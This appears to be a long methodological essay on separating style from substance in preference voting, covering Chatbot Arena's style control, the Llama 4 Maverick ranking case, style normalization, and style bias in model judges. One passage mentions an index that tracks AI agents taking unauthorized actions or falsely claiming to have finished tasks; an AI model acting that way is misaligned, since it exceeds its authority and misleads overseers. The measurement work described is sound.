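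LMSYS measures length in tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes. It divides the difference in length between two answers by their combined length, so the same difference counts for less when the answers are long. Twenty extra tokens give a *z* of 0.33 when the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 520 and 500.

Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, and A's answers have 500 tokens while B's have 300. Then *z* is 200/800, or 0.25. If *g* is 1, length contributes 0.25 to A's log-odds of winning, which are 0.405. The remaining 0.155 corresponds to a win rate of about 54%, so A would still be ahead if the answers were equally long. If *g* is 2, length contributes 0.5, the remainder is −0.095, and A's adjusted win rate falls to about 48%.

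The result therefore depends on *g*, which the regression estimates from the same votes as the strengths. This works because a model's answers vary in length. Suppose A wins 60% of votes when *z* is 0.25 but 54% when the answers are equally long. The models are the same in both cases, so the regression attributes the difference to length and puts *g* at about 1. If A always wrote 500 tokens and B always wrote 300, we couldn't tell from votes between them whether people liked A's length or its advice.

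#### Length control on AlpacaEval

LMSYS adapted the method from a correction to AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which a language model judges each AI model's answers against a baseline model's. Developers could raise a model's score by making its answers longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) therefore predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length, then estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. *RainbowPO* (2024) reports that the correction raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.93 to 0.98.

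That is good evidence that the correction made the AI judge's rankings more like human voters', but it doesn't show that the corrected ranking is free of length effects. People's own preference for longer answers still affected the Arena ranking used for comparison, because LMSYS didn't introduce style control until four months after the correction came out.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the correction needs some long and some short answers from every model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for them. If a model writes only long answers, the software still prints an adjusted score, but the score depends on extrapolation from other models. The paper suggests also prompting such a model for shorter answers.

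### Which models rose and fell

LMSYS controlled for length, headings, lists and bold type. It put these features on a common scale to compare their coefficients, so the figures below are not values of *g* from the example. Length had a coefficient of 0.249, while lists had 0.031, headings 0.024 and bold type 0.019. If one unit on this scale is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one unit longer than its rival would win about 56% of votes between equally strong models. An answer one unit higher on lists would win just under 51%.

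Long answers tend to contain more lists and headings. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because lists then stood in for length. LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant factor and formatting was secondary.

The adjustment changed the order of the leaderboard considerably, although the top model, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first. The table shows the overall ranks of some models that moved. Tied models share a rank.

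| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Before the adjustment for style, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, both small versions of larger models, tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Afterwards, they ranked well below it. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, and GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh. The adjusted order better matched the impressions of some observers, who had wondered why Claude ranked so low and GPT-4o mini so high. That is mildly encouraging, but their impressions could have been wrong.

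Claude 3 Opus rose much further in the rankings when LMSYS controlled only for formatting than when it controlled only for length. A style feature's coefficient measures how voters respond to it on average, but a model's change in rank also depends on how unusual its style is. Formatting can therefore greatly affect one model's rank even if it has little effect on most votes.

The coefficients also vary between groups of votes. *RSI Arena* (2026) applied the same method to its two stages of voting and estimated the coefficient for length at 0.169 in the first and 0.394 in the second. The 95% interval for the first stage ran from −0.036 to 0.370, so those votes alone couldn't establish that people preferred longer answers. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found fairly stable coefficients on the much larger Chatbot Arena between April and July 2025.

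### Tone and emoji

In April 2025, the site, by then called LMArena, extended the method to emotional tone. For *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, its researchers counted the emoji in each model's answers and had Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, assign one of five tones to the model's side of the conversation. They told Gemini to judge only the chatbot's manner, ignoring the user's messages and how cheerful or gloomy the subject was.

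| Tone | Description given to the classifier, shortened | Coefficient, controlling for length and formatting | Coefficient, without those controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | Extremely enthusiastic, very cheerful | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive | Friendly, supportive | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral | Calm, factual, minimal emotion | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative | Slightly dismissive, mildly critical | −0.043 | −0.052 |
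| Very negative | Strongly dismissive, angry, sarcastic | −0.003 | 0.001 |

Voters preferred positive answers to neutral ones, but the coefficients for positivity were small compared with the 0.238 for length in the same analysis. The number of emoji made almost no difference (−0.004). Two expressive models, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, fell in the adjusted ranking, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

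Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but this raw win rate doesn't account for which models wrote the answers or how long they were. It sounds more impressive than the coefficients, but the very positive answers may have come more often from newer and better models.

Angry or sarcastic answers were an exception to the general pattern and beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena suggests that some users had asked for them with prompts such as "Roast me". When a user asks for an insult, giving one is a correct response, so the tone is part of the substance.

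Tone is also hard to separate from correctness in LMArena's sample answers. The one labelled "negative" scolds a user for mentioning that Sally is a girl and then says she has seven sisters, when the puzzle implies that she has one. A voter could have marked it down for its rudeness or its arithmetic. The one labelled "very negative" tells a user that nobody ever carried Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge and that the question is nonsense. It is blunt, but it correctly rejects a false premise that a more agreeable model might have accepted.

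The tone coefficients may also be too small because Gemini probably mislabelled some conversations, and random errors in measuring a feature weaken its apparent effect. Software can count tokens far more accurately than it can judge warmth, so length may look more dominant than it is.

### The Llama 4 Maverick case

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and promoted its Maverick model's high rank on LMArena. The ranked model was an "experimental chat version" that Meta had not released to the public. It ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. With style control, it fell to fifth (The Decoder, 2025).

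LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head comparisons. In these, the model consistently wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoji. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also added the public version to the site, where it ranked 32nd a few days later.

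Style control therefore lowered the tuned version by three places, while replacing that version with the public one lowered the model's rank by thirty. Ranks exaggerate this contrast, because many models had nearly the same score. The two versions may also have differed in substance. But if much of the difference was style, as LMArena's account suggests, then counting tokens, headings, lists and bold type missed most of it. Emoji probably don't explain the rest, since their coefficient was close to zero in LMArena's analysis. Features such as enthusiasm, flattery or a chatty persona are more plausible explanations, though we can't tell from the rankings which of them mattered.

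LMArena announced that it would change its policies because of the case. The site's rules had already limited the leaderboard to models available to third parties (LMSYS, 2024). Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) now allows a developer to list a model shortly before its public release only if the developer confirms in writing that the tested and public versions are identical. Arena removes the model if they differ. These rules stop developers from ranking one model and releasing another, but not from releasing a model tuned to please voters. Developers may also test several unnamed variants before choosing which to release, so they can still select for appealing style that Arena doesn't measure.

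### How Arena applies style control now

Arena's leaderboard has applied style control by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena*. Arena publishes scores with and without it for text, user-uploaded images, documents and web search. Arena planned to add sentiment control to every category, but its published leaderboard data include no separate version with sentiment control.

The search leaderboard has used the plain Bradley-Terry model by default since August 2025 because Arena noticed that style affected votes differently there. For example, a search answer may be long because it cites many sources, and a correction based on ordinary chat would treat that length like padding.

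The method also works for influences other than style. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. It found that voters favoured the answer on the left and that a model had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term to the equation for each of these effects. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* describes the company's software for these calculations, which includes style control and is free to use, so an organizer could run the same analysis on a panel's votes.

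### What the adjustment can get wrong

LMSYS acknowledged in 2024 that its analysis was observational, so raters may have preferred longer answers partly because they were better, as with the PRISM data. It gave the example of a model that writes out its reasoning, which makes the answer longer but can also make it more accurate.

If longer answers are also more accurate and voters reward the accuracy, the regression attributes their approval to length and makes *g*, the estimated effect of length, too large. The adjustment then lowers the ratings of models too much when their answers are long because they contain more useful information. If models instead ramble when they don't know the answer, voters will reject many long answers for their content, and *g* will be too small. Researchers can avoid both errors by randomly varying the style of answers, which LMSYS hoped to do.

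Whether a feature counts as style can also be debatable. *MedArena* (2026) collected clinicians' votes on answers to medical questions and controlled for length, formatting and the presence of citations. Citations let a doctor check a claim before acting on it, so removing their effect could penalize a model for being easier to verify, though they can also be decoration, especially if nobody opens them.

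Any style feature the analysis doesn't measure can still affect a model's adjusted score. Arena's standard features leave out vocabulary and persona. They also leave out confident wording, which made people more trusting in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which applied the method to a French voting site called compar:IA, therefore warns against treating an adjusted score as a measure of skill alone.

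The standard equation also uses a single *g* for all voters and topics, so opposite preferences about length can cancel out, as they can with warmth. An organizer could estimate *g* separately for different groups or topics, but each estimate would use fewer votes.

### Votes about values

Researchers who adjust votes for style on factual or mathematical questions can check whether the new ranking better matches how often each model answers correctly. Questions about contested values have no answer key, so if a panel prefers policy Q before the adjustment and policy P after it, researchers have no such way to check which ranking is closer to the truth.

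Arena uses different evidence for some questions of conduct. For its Alignment Index, launched in October 2026, it looks for failures, such as unauthorized actions or false claims to have finished, in real sessions where models carry out tasks. This method suits behaviour that nearly everyone condemns, but not disagreements about how a model should answer a moral question.

Choosing which style features to control for also involves moral judgment when a panel is rating values. LMSYS suggested that researchers could control for words associated with refusal. On a general leaderboard, that might help separate how a model declines from how well it answers. But in the case of the manager who wants to avoid hiring women, the refusal is the main thing the panel is judging, and removing its effect would hide the panel's verdict. Sentiment control raises a similar problem if members think a model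 ought to treat people kindly.

Even length can be part of a policy, since policy Q's lists of considerations tend to be longer than policy P's verdicts. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that Q's answers have 500 tokens, P's have 300, and Q wins 60% of the panel's votes. After adjustment for length, Q stays ahead if *g* is 1 and falls behind if *g* is 2. But members who prefer Q may like it because it discusses more considerations, and subtracting the effect of length would then subtract some of their reason for choosing it.

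An organizer can at least report how large *g* would have to be to change the conclusion. Dividing the log-odds of 0.405 by the *z* of 0.25 gives 1.62, so Q keeps its lead unless *g* exceeds 1.62. Readers can then judge whether such a strong response to length is believable. The organizer should also choose the style features before seeing the votes, so that it can't pick the set that favours its preferred policy.

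Using a value of *g* from Arena would be risky because its visitors ask about other things. In the 2025 data that LMArena analysed, about 26% of prompts involved coding and 12% involved creative writing. People may value brevity more in a coding answer than in advice about a sister's diary.

The panel could instead estimate *g* itself by judging pairs of answers that follow the same policy but differ in length. The policy's strength cancels out, so the log-odds of choosing the longer answer should equal *g* × *z*. If members choose the longer answer 56% of the time when *z* is 0.25, then *g* is about 1. If the longer answers also contain better reasons, the estimate will have the same flaw as Arena's.

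This may take more votes than a small panel can provide. With 1,000 independent votes on such pairs, the 95% margin of error for *g* is about 0.5 either way, which puts Q's adjusted win rate between 51% and 57%. With 250 votes, the margin doubles, so the adjusted win rate could be anywhere from 48% to 60%, and the organizer couldn't say which policy the panel would prefer at equal length.

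## Rewriting answers in one style and showing plain text

An organizer can change what the panel reads instead of adjusting the votes afterwards. Plain-text rendering removes headings, bold type, lists, emoji and branding but keeps the model's words. It is quick and fairly safe, but it leaves most of the style in place because most of the style is in the words. Style normalization rewrites all the answers in one style. This can remove much more of the style, but it can also change the substance.

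### One answer in three versions

Suppose a model gives this reply to the person who read a sister's diary out of worry:

> **You meant well 💛**
>
> You must have been frightened for her, and I'm so sorry. But I'm sure of this: reading her diary was wrong.
>
> - **Privacy:** She hadn't agreed to let you read it.
> - **Trust:** She may now hide more from you.
>
> Tell her what you did, and apologize.

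Plain-text rendering turns it into this:

> You meant well, and you must have been frightened for her. I'm so sorry. But I'm sure that reading her diary was wrong. She hadn't agreed to let you read it, and she may now trust you less and hide more from you. I think you should tell her what you did and apologize.

A normalized version might read:

> Reading your sister's diary was wrong. She had not agreed to let you read it, and she may now hide more from you. You should tell her what you did and apologize.

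| Cue | After plain-text rendering | After normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Heading, bold type, bullets, emoji | Gone | Gone |
| Length | 48 words, as before | 32 words |
| Expressed certainty ("I'm sure of this") | Stays | Gone |
| Warmth ("You must have been frightened") | Stays, apart from the heart | Gone |
| Vocabulary and rhythm | Stay | Replaced by the common style |
| Number and order of reasons | Stay | Stay |
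| Verdict, advice and the hedge "may" | Stay | Stay, if the rewriter is careful |

The normalized version also drops "You meant well", which is a moral judgement about the person as well as a kind remark. An organizer who wants the panel to assess that judgement would have to keep it in neutral words, such as "Your motive was good." Someone has to make decisions like this for every answer. If tone is part of the conduct under review, the organizer shouldn't remove it at all.

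### What plain text is likely to change

Showing answers in plain text probably does little to reduce the influence of length, confidence or warmth, because all three depend on wording, which it doesn't change. This is an inference from experiments that tested the features separately. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments put more trust in longer explanations and in the phrase "I am sure", and plain text would keep both. On Chatbot Arena, length affected votes far more than layout or emoji did, so plain text removes the features that seem to matter least to the average voter. It could still matter for a model whose formatting is unusually heavy or light.

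Showing answers as plain text can also create a new difference between them. In the diary reply, the labels "Privacy:" and "Trust:" made sense as bold headings in a list but look odd in the middle of a paragraph. A long answer written around headings becomes a dense block of text, while an answer already in prose reads as well as before. Raters may then mark down the answer that had headings for clumsiness the organizer introduced. It helps to keep paragraph breaks, and to keep numbers where the order of steps matters.

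### Tests with human raters

Few experiments have tested either method directly with human raters, and fewer still have used answers to moral questions. In *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), two people compared 30 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in Markdown, which adds headings, bold type and lists. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average. Even if all 60 choices were independent, the 95% interval would be about 44% to 70%, so the result is compatible with no preference or a fairly strong one.

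In the closest test on moral answers, Garcia and colleagues had a model shorten an older model's justifications and add typos. An earlier version of their paper, *The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024), reported that the gap in agreement between human and AI responses did not change significantly across the three sets of responses (p = 0.07). That comparison apparently combined all types of scenario, whereas the later version found a difference on personal dilemmas. Garcia and colleagues rewrote only the AI answers, but a panel comparing two policies for the same model would need both sets rewritten.

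Two studies of scientific writing show that rewriting can change what people prefer. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), 45% of participants chose research abstracts that a language model had edited, while 27% to 28% chose abstracts written by people and a similar share chose abstracts written entirely by a model. Most of this preference came from one experimental condition. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compared original and rewritten texts on several scales, and the rewrites gained most on clarity and excitement. However, readers preferred the original in a substantial share of cases and had no clear preference in many others.

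These studies can't show how much normalization would reduce the effect of style on approval of values, because they were about science and the editing may have improved the content. Using a common style would probably make ratings depend more on substance, since it removes differences that mattered in other experiments. But no result here gives the size of that improvement, so an organizer shouldn't promise a specific one.

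### How rewriting changes substance

A rewriter can change an argument even when asked to correct only its grammar. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three language models revise 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021, then compared the results with the students' own revisions of the same drafts.

One student wrote that because the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons, perhaps America is not ready" for such cars. Claude Haiku, told to edit the grammar, reversed the comparison to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but still concluded that America is not ready, so the reason no longer supported the conclusion. It also deleted "perhaps" and added that the country would be unready only until it could introduce the cars efficiently.

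Another essay favoured self-driving cars but first listed four objections, including that the cars would take profits from other industries. When asked for a general revision, GPT-5 mini kept the verdict but replaced the four objections with a remark that the technology is imperfect. Someone who checked only the verdict would have accepted this rewrite. On a moral question, objections like these could persuade a rater that the model has considered both sides.

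Even when asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%. The students' own revisions usually changed each part of speech by less than 5%. Removing "I" and "you" makes moral advice more impersonal, which may be what an organizer wants, but it can also hide who should do what, as when "You should apologize" becomes "An apology would be appropriate."

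In the main comparison, the models also received an expert's feedback on each essay, which may have led the models to change some of the content. The study measured overall change in meaning with embeddings, numerical summaries of a text that can change with wording as well as meaning. The altered sentences are therefore stronger evidence than the average embedding distances. They show that a model can alter meaning when it rewrites, but not how often it would do so if told to preserve every claim.

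Two changes are especially likely to mislead a panel on values. One is dropping a hedge, which turns a possibility into a prediction when "She may now hide more from you" becomes "She will now hide more from you". The other is softening a refusal, as when "I can't help you avoid hiring women, because it's illegal" becomes "It would be better not to do this, as it could cause legal problems." This replaces a refusal and a statement that the act is illegal with mild advice and a mention of risk. A rater who rejects the softened version might have accepted the original.

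### A protocol for normalization

An organizer can catch many of these changes by writing down the substance before anyone rewrites it:

1. Two people list every claim, recommendation, refusal and reason in the original answer, along with how strongly the answer states each one. They work separately and then settle their differences.
2. The organizer writes one specification for the common style, covering length, vocabulary, sentence structure, forms of address and expressions of feeling. It also says which remarks count as substance.
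3. A person or a model rewrites every answer to this specification, including those that already seem plain.
4. Other people compare each rewrite with the list. They mark each item as kept, weakened, strengthened or missing, and they mark anything new.
5. The rewriter corrects any change, and the checkers look again. The organizer drops an answer that nobody can rewrite faithfully and reports how many were dropped under each policy.
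6. The panel rates the versions that passed.

For the diary reply, the list would have five entries: reading the diary was wrong, the sister hadn't agreed, she may now hide more, the person should tell her, and the person should apologize. It would have six if the organizer counts the judgement about motive as substance. The checkers shouldn't know which policy the developer prefers, because people more easily overlook a helpful addition in an answer they hope will win.

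Rewriting every answer matters because rewriting can itself affect approval. If a model rewrote only the ornate answers, the panel would compare edited text with unedited text. The common style will still affect approval somewhat, and a model asked to write neutrally may produce polished prose that raises approval of both policies above a threshold.

A stricter method is possible when answers differ only in a short verdict. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a study of language models as judges, used a prompt that produces two responses identical except for the essence of the answer. An organizer could likewise put "Yes, you should tell her" and "No, you don't have to tell her" into the same surrounding text. This controls style almost completely, but it can't represent policies that differ in the reasons they give, because a sentence that explains one verdict would make no sense after the other.

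#### How often careful rewrites fail

The best figures on failed rewrites come from a study of research ideas. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built SciStyleBench, a test with 600 ideas from conference papers. The language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote 15 versions of each idea. Some versions were meant to change only the style, and two human annotators checked a sample of these to see whether the research question, method, contribution and other content had stayed the same.

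| Type of rewrite (40 pairs each) | Substance preserved | Same perceived quality |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 97.5% | 95.0% |
| Plain, without rhetoric | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| Wordy | 92.5% | 90.0% |
| Overconfident | 92.5% | 90.0% |
| Grand narrative | 90.0% | 87.5% |
| Visionary, novel and practical claims combined | 87.5% | 82.5% |

The overall rate in these figures is 92.5% of 240 pairs, although the paper's text gives 93.1% of 320. More dramatic rewriting seems to damage more of the content, but each row has only 40 pairs, so the differences between neighbouring rows are too small to rank them.

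The plain version is closest to what a panel would need, and it failed in 2 of 40 cases. If a panel's rewrites failed independently at that rate (5%), about one in ten comparisons of two answers would contain at least one altered answer (1 − 0.95² = 0.0975). That could matter when two policies are only a few points apart. Moral reasons may also be harder to preserve than research methods, because changing "should" to "could" can change the advice. The human check is therefore worth doing, even though it is the slowest part of the protocol.

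### Why a model is a weak check

Having a language model check that the rewritten answers keep their original substance would be much cheaper. Models already judge other models' answers, but several experiments show that style strongly influences their judgments and that they can miss differences in content.

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) asked judge models to compare answers overall and on five criteria. Across the models being compared, style scores had a correlation of 0.999 with overall scores, compared with 0.881 for correctness and 0.727 for safety. This doesn't prove that style decided the overall score, because the judge gave all the scores together and its general preference may have influenced its style score (a halo effect).

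In a second experiment, Feuer and colleagues damaged one model's answers in different ways and measured how much its score fell. The score was the model's win rate against an older GPT-4 model, as judged by GPT-4o mini.

| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Blander, more repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

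The researchers changed the facts by hand, while a model changed the style and was told to leave factual claims alone. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because sarcasm runs through a whole answer and an error occupies one place. A panel might also have good reason to reject an obnoxious reply. But a judge that deducts so little for a false central claim is a poor safeguard against such errors. Compressing an answer lowered its score far more, although this may have removed useful detail along with padding.

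A model may even identify an error and then disregard it in its verdict. In Wu and Aji's study, GPT-4's judgments gave answers with several minor factual errors a rating of 1,206 and short correct answers 1,096, which corresponds to an expected score of about 65% for the flawed answers. In some cases, GPT-4 identified major errors in an answer but still preferred it to a short correct one.

#### SciStyleBench's results for judges

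Ji and colleagues tested judges on versions whose substance they had changed. A hollow version lost its supporting content but stayed persuasive, a flawed one contained bad logic, and an enriched one had more content. The researchers counted how often a judge gave the better version a strictly higher score.

Four general-purpose models did so in 50% of pairs on average. When the strong idea was in plain prose and the weak one in persuasive prose, the strong idea scored higher 55% of the time. In about half the cases, then, the models failed to register a difference that the researchers had built in. This doesn't mean that they were guessing, because ties counted as failures.

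Individual models varied widely around these averages. Without background literature, Qwen3.5-4B, a small Alibaba model, recognized better substance in 86% of pairs, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B did so in 2%. All the judges were open models, several of them small, and the strongest current systems may do much better. An organizer who wants to use a model as a judge should first test it on rewrites with planted changes.

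Consistency alone doesn't show that a judge is good, since a checker that passes every rewrite would also look consistent. OpenReviewer, a model trained to review scientific papers, showed almost no style bias when given background literature from the idea's field, but it never scored the better version higher, apparently because it gave nearly every version the same score.

Instructing the judges to consider style before scoring made little difference. They recognized better substance in 55% of pairs, up from 50%, but the style-bias index also rose slightly, from 0.566 to 0.581. In a separate comparison with Qwen3.5-4B, the instruction made all three measures worse. Ji and colleagues did better with SciStyleExtractor, a small trained model that identifies an idea's style and provides guidance on how the judge should allow for it. The judges then recognized better substance in 76% of pairs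 and preferred the plain strong idea in 90%, but the style-bias index fell only to 0.501.

Standardizing the text first doesn't necessarily make a model judge grade accurately either. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) rewrote 72 student math answers that a model had badly misgraded, putting them in a standard format but keeping their logic. The model still made a serious error on 88.9% of them, because its difficulty was mostly with the students' reasoning, which the rewriting had preserved.

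In most of these experiments, models judged quality. The protocol involves a narrower check, such as whether the rewrite still says that the sister hadn't agreed, and models may well be better at that. They could reasonably do a first pass and flag missing items for people to examine, as long as people also check the rewrites that the models approve.

### Reducing the AI-like style at its source

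A developer could also try to stop the model from writing in a recognizable style in the first place. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, traced much of that style to post-training, the stage that turns a model that only continues text into an assistant. They had assistants and models without post-training continue the same openings of human texts at similar lengths. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 98.5% of the assistants' continuations and 9.2% of the other models'.

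The researchers then averaged the difference between the two models' internal activity over 25 examples and removed that component while the assistant wrote. Pangram's detection rate fell by 73 to 98 percentage points for eight of the eleven assistants, but by less than six for two others. Other detectors also flagged the new text less often in most cases, so the effect was not limited to Pangram.

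This is useful evidence that researchers can measure AI-like style and reduce it without rewriting, but the method can't yet replace normalization on a values panel. The altered model writes a new answer, whose verdict and reasons may differ from the original's. Post-training also shapes refusals and expressed opinions, so removing part of its effect could change the policy the panel is supposed to judge. Anand and colleagues found the new text relevant and coherent in a qualitative analysis, but detection rates don't measure whether people would approve of it more or less. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, which outside organizers seldom have.

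After normalization, an organizer could run a detector on the answers from both policies and compare how often it flags each policy's answers. A large difference would suggest that the styles still don't match, although equal rates wouldn't prove that they do.

### Showing both policies in both styles

Normalization shows how a panel rates answers in one style, but the public will read them in another. A crossed design covers both by showing every substance in every style. Take again policy P, under which the model gives its own verdict, and policy Q, under which it sets out the considerations. People rewrite each policy's answers in plain and in polished prose, check both versions against the same list, and assign raters to versions at random. Suppose polish helps Q a little less than in the earlier example:

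| | Plain | Polished | Effect of polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy P | 4.0 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| Policy Q | 4.4 | 5.0 | 0.6 |
| Q's lead over P | 0.4 | 0.2 | |

The average effect of style is the mean of the two effects of polish:

*style effect = (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.7*

The average effect of the policy, which can be called the value effect, is the mean of Q's two leads:

*value effect = (0.4 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.3*

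Polish therefore affects these ratings more than twice as much as the choice of policy does, and it halves the visible difference between P and Q. Raters may enjoy the polished answers and pay less attention to whether the model gives a verdict, or polish may suit a confident verdict better than a list of considerations. The averages don't show which explanation is right, but the simple model, in which style adds the same amount to every answer, doesn't fit them.

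A panel that saw only the plain versions would prefer Q and rate both policies below the 4.5 threshold. The organizer wouldn't learn that polish raises both above it, or that users of the finished product will see much less difference between them.

With both columns, the organizer can also show members the 0.7-point effect, which the plain column alone would not reveal, and ask whether they would want it to count.

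Cheng and colleagues used this kind of design to separate flattery from tone, so it is practical with ordinary online samples, but it needs enough raters. If each of 1,000 raters scores one answer, 250 see each combination, and scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, the 95% margin is about 0.19 points for the average effects of style and policy, which is enough to detect both. The margin for the change in Q's lead is about 0.37, so a change of 0.2 could easily be chance. Detecting it reliably would take several thousand raters, or fewer raters who each judge several answers. Either way, the panel should see many questions, because otherwise the wording of a single answer could be mistaken for the effect of a policy.

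### Cheaper measures

#### Separate scales

An organizer can ask raters about manner and substance separately, for example "How well does this reply speak to the person?" and "How acceptable is what it advises?" This takes almost no extra work. Raters can then record that they liked the tone, which may make them less inclined to reward it in their other ratings.

The evidence that asking separate questions works is mixed. Participants in Aharoni and colleagues' study answered the ten questions differently, strongly favouring GPT-4 on intelligence but showing no preference on compassion. But separate questions barely helped Wu and Aji's crowd workers penalize errors. Hosking and colleagues found that an assertive tone affected even the marking of specific errors, so tone can still influence answers to narrow questions.

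Separate scales are therefore worth including, but they don't isolate substance on their own. A values panel could also ask about the verdict and the justification separately, as Garcia and colleagues did, because someone may agree that the diary reader should apologize but reject the reasons given.

#### Warnings

A warning might read: "Some replies are better written than others. Please judge only what they recommend." A similar explanation stopped handwriting from affecting graders' marks. But the readers Oppenheimer tested overcorrected for a hard-to-read font, and Liao and Sundar's warning icon did not lower trust.

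A stronger warning can also backfire with model judges. Ji and colleagues had a large model tell their judges what style an idea was written in and how to allow for it. The judges became much better at preferring strong ideas written plainly to weak ones written persuasively, but their style-bias index rose from 0.566 to 0.999, which suggests that they had started to penalize ornate prose. People may react differently, so this result is only a reason for caution.

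The safest course is to give the warning to a random half of the panel. If the two halves agree, the warning made little difference. If they disagree, approval depends on how raters think about style, but the comparison doesn't show which half is closer to the panel's considered view.

#### Questions about the recommendation

Before rating a reply, members could summarize its advice in a few words. This would identify raters who skim. For example, someone who writes "be kinder to your sister" after reading the diary reply has missed the advice to confess and apologize. No experiment described here tested whether this step reduces style effects, but it is a sensible minimum because raters have to notice a recommendation before they can approve of it.

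The organizer could also ask a separate group about the recommendation alone: "Should someone who has read a sister's diary tell her and apologize?" If 60% of this group say yes and 85% of the panel approve of the full reply, something other than the recommendation is raising approval. That could be the prose, but it could also be the reasons, which the question leaves out.

#### Choosing answers that already match

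An organizer who can find answers that are already alike doesn't need to rewrite them. *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) selected pairs of fact-checking articles with similar average lengths, 351 for those written by people and 334 for those written by language models. Ninety-nine people then compared them. Selecting articles this way leaves their wording intact, which avoids the risks of a careless rewrite.

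Matching works only for features that the organizer can measure, and it can make the sample unrepresentative. If policy Q normally produces long lists of considerations, its few short answers may be to the questions that raise the fewest considerations. A panel could then judge those answers fairly and still reach a verdict that doesn't apply to the rest.
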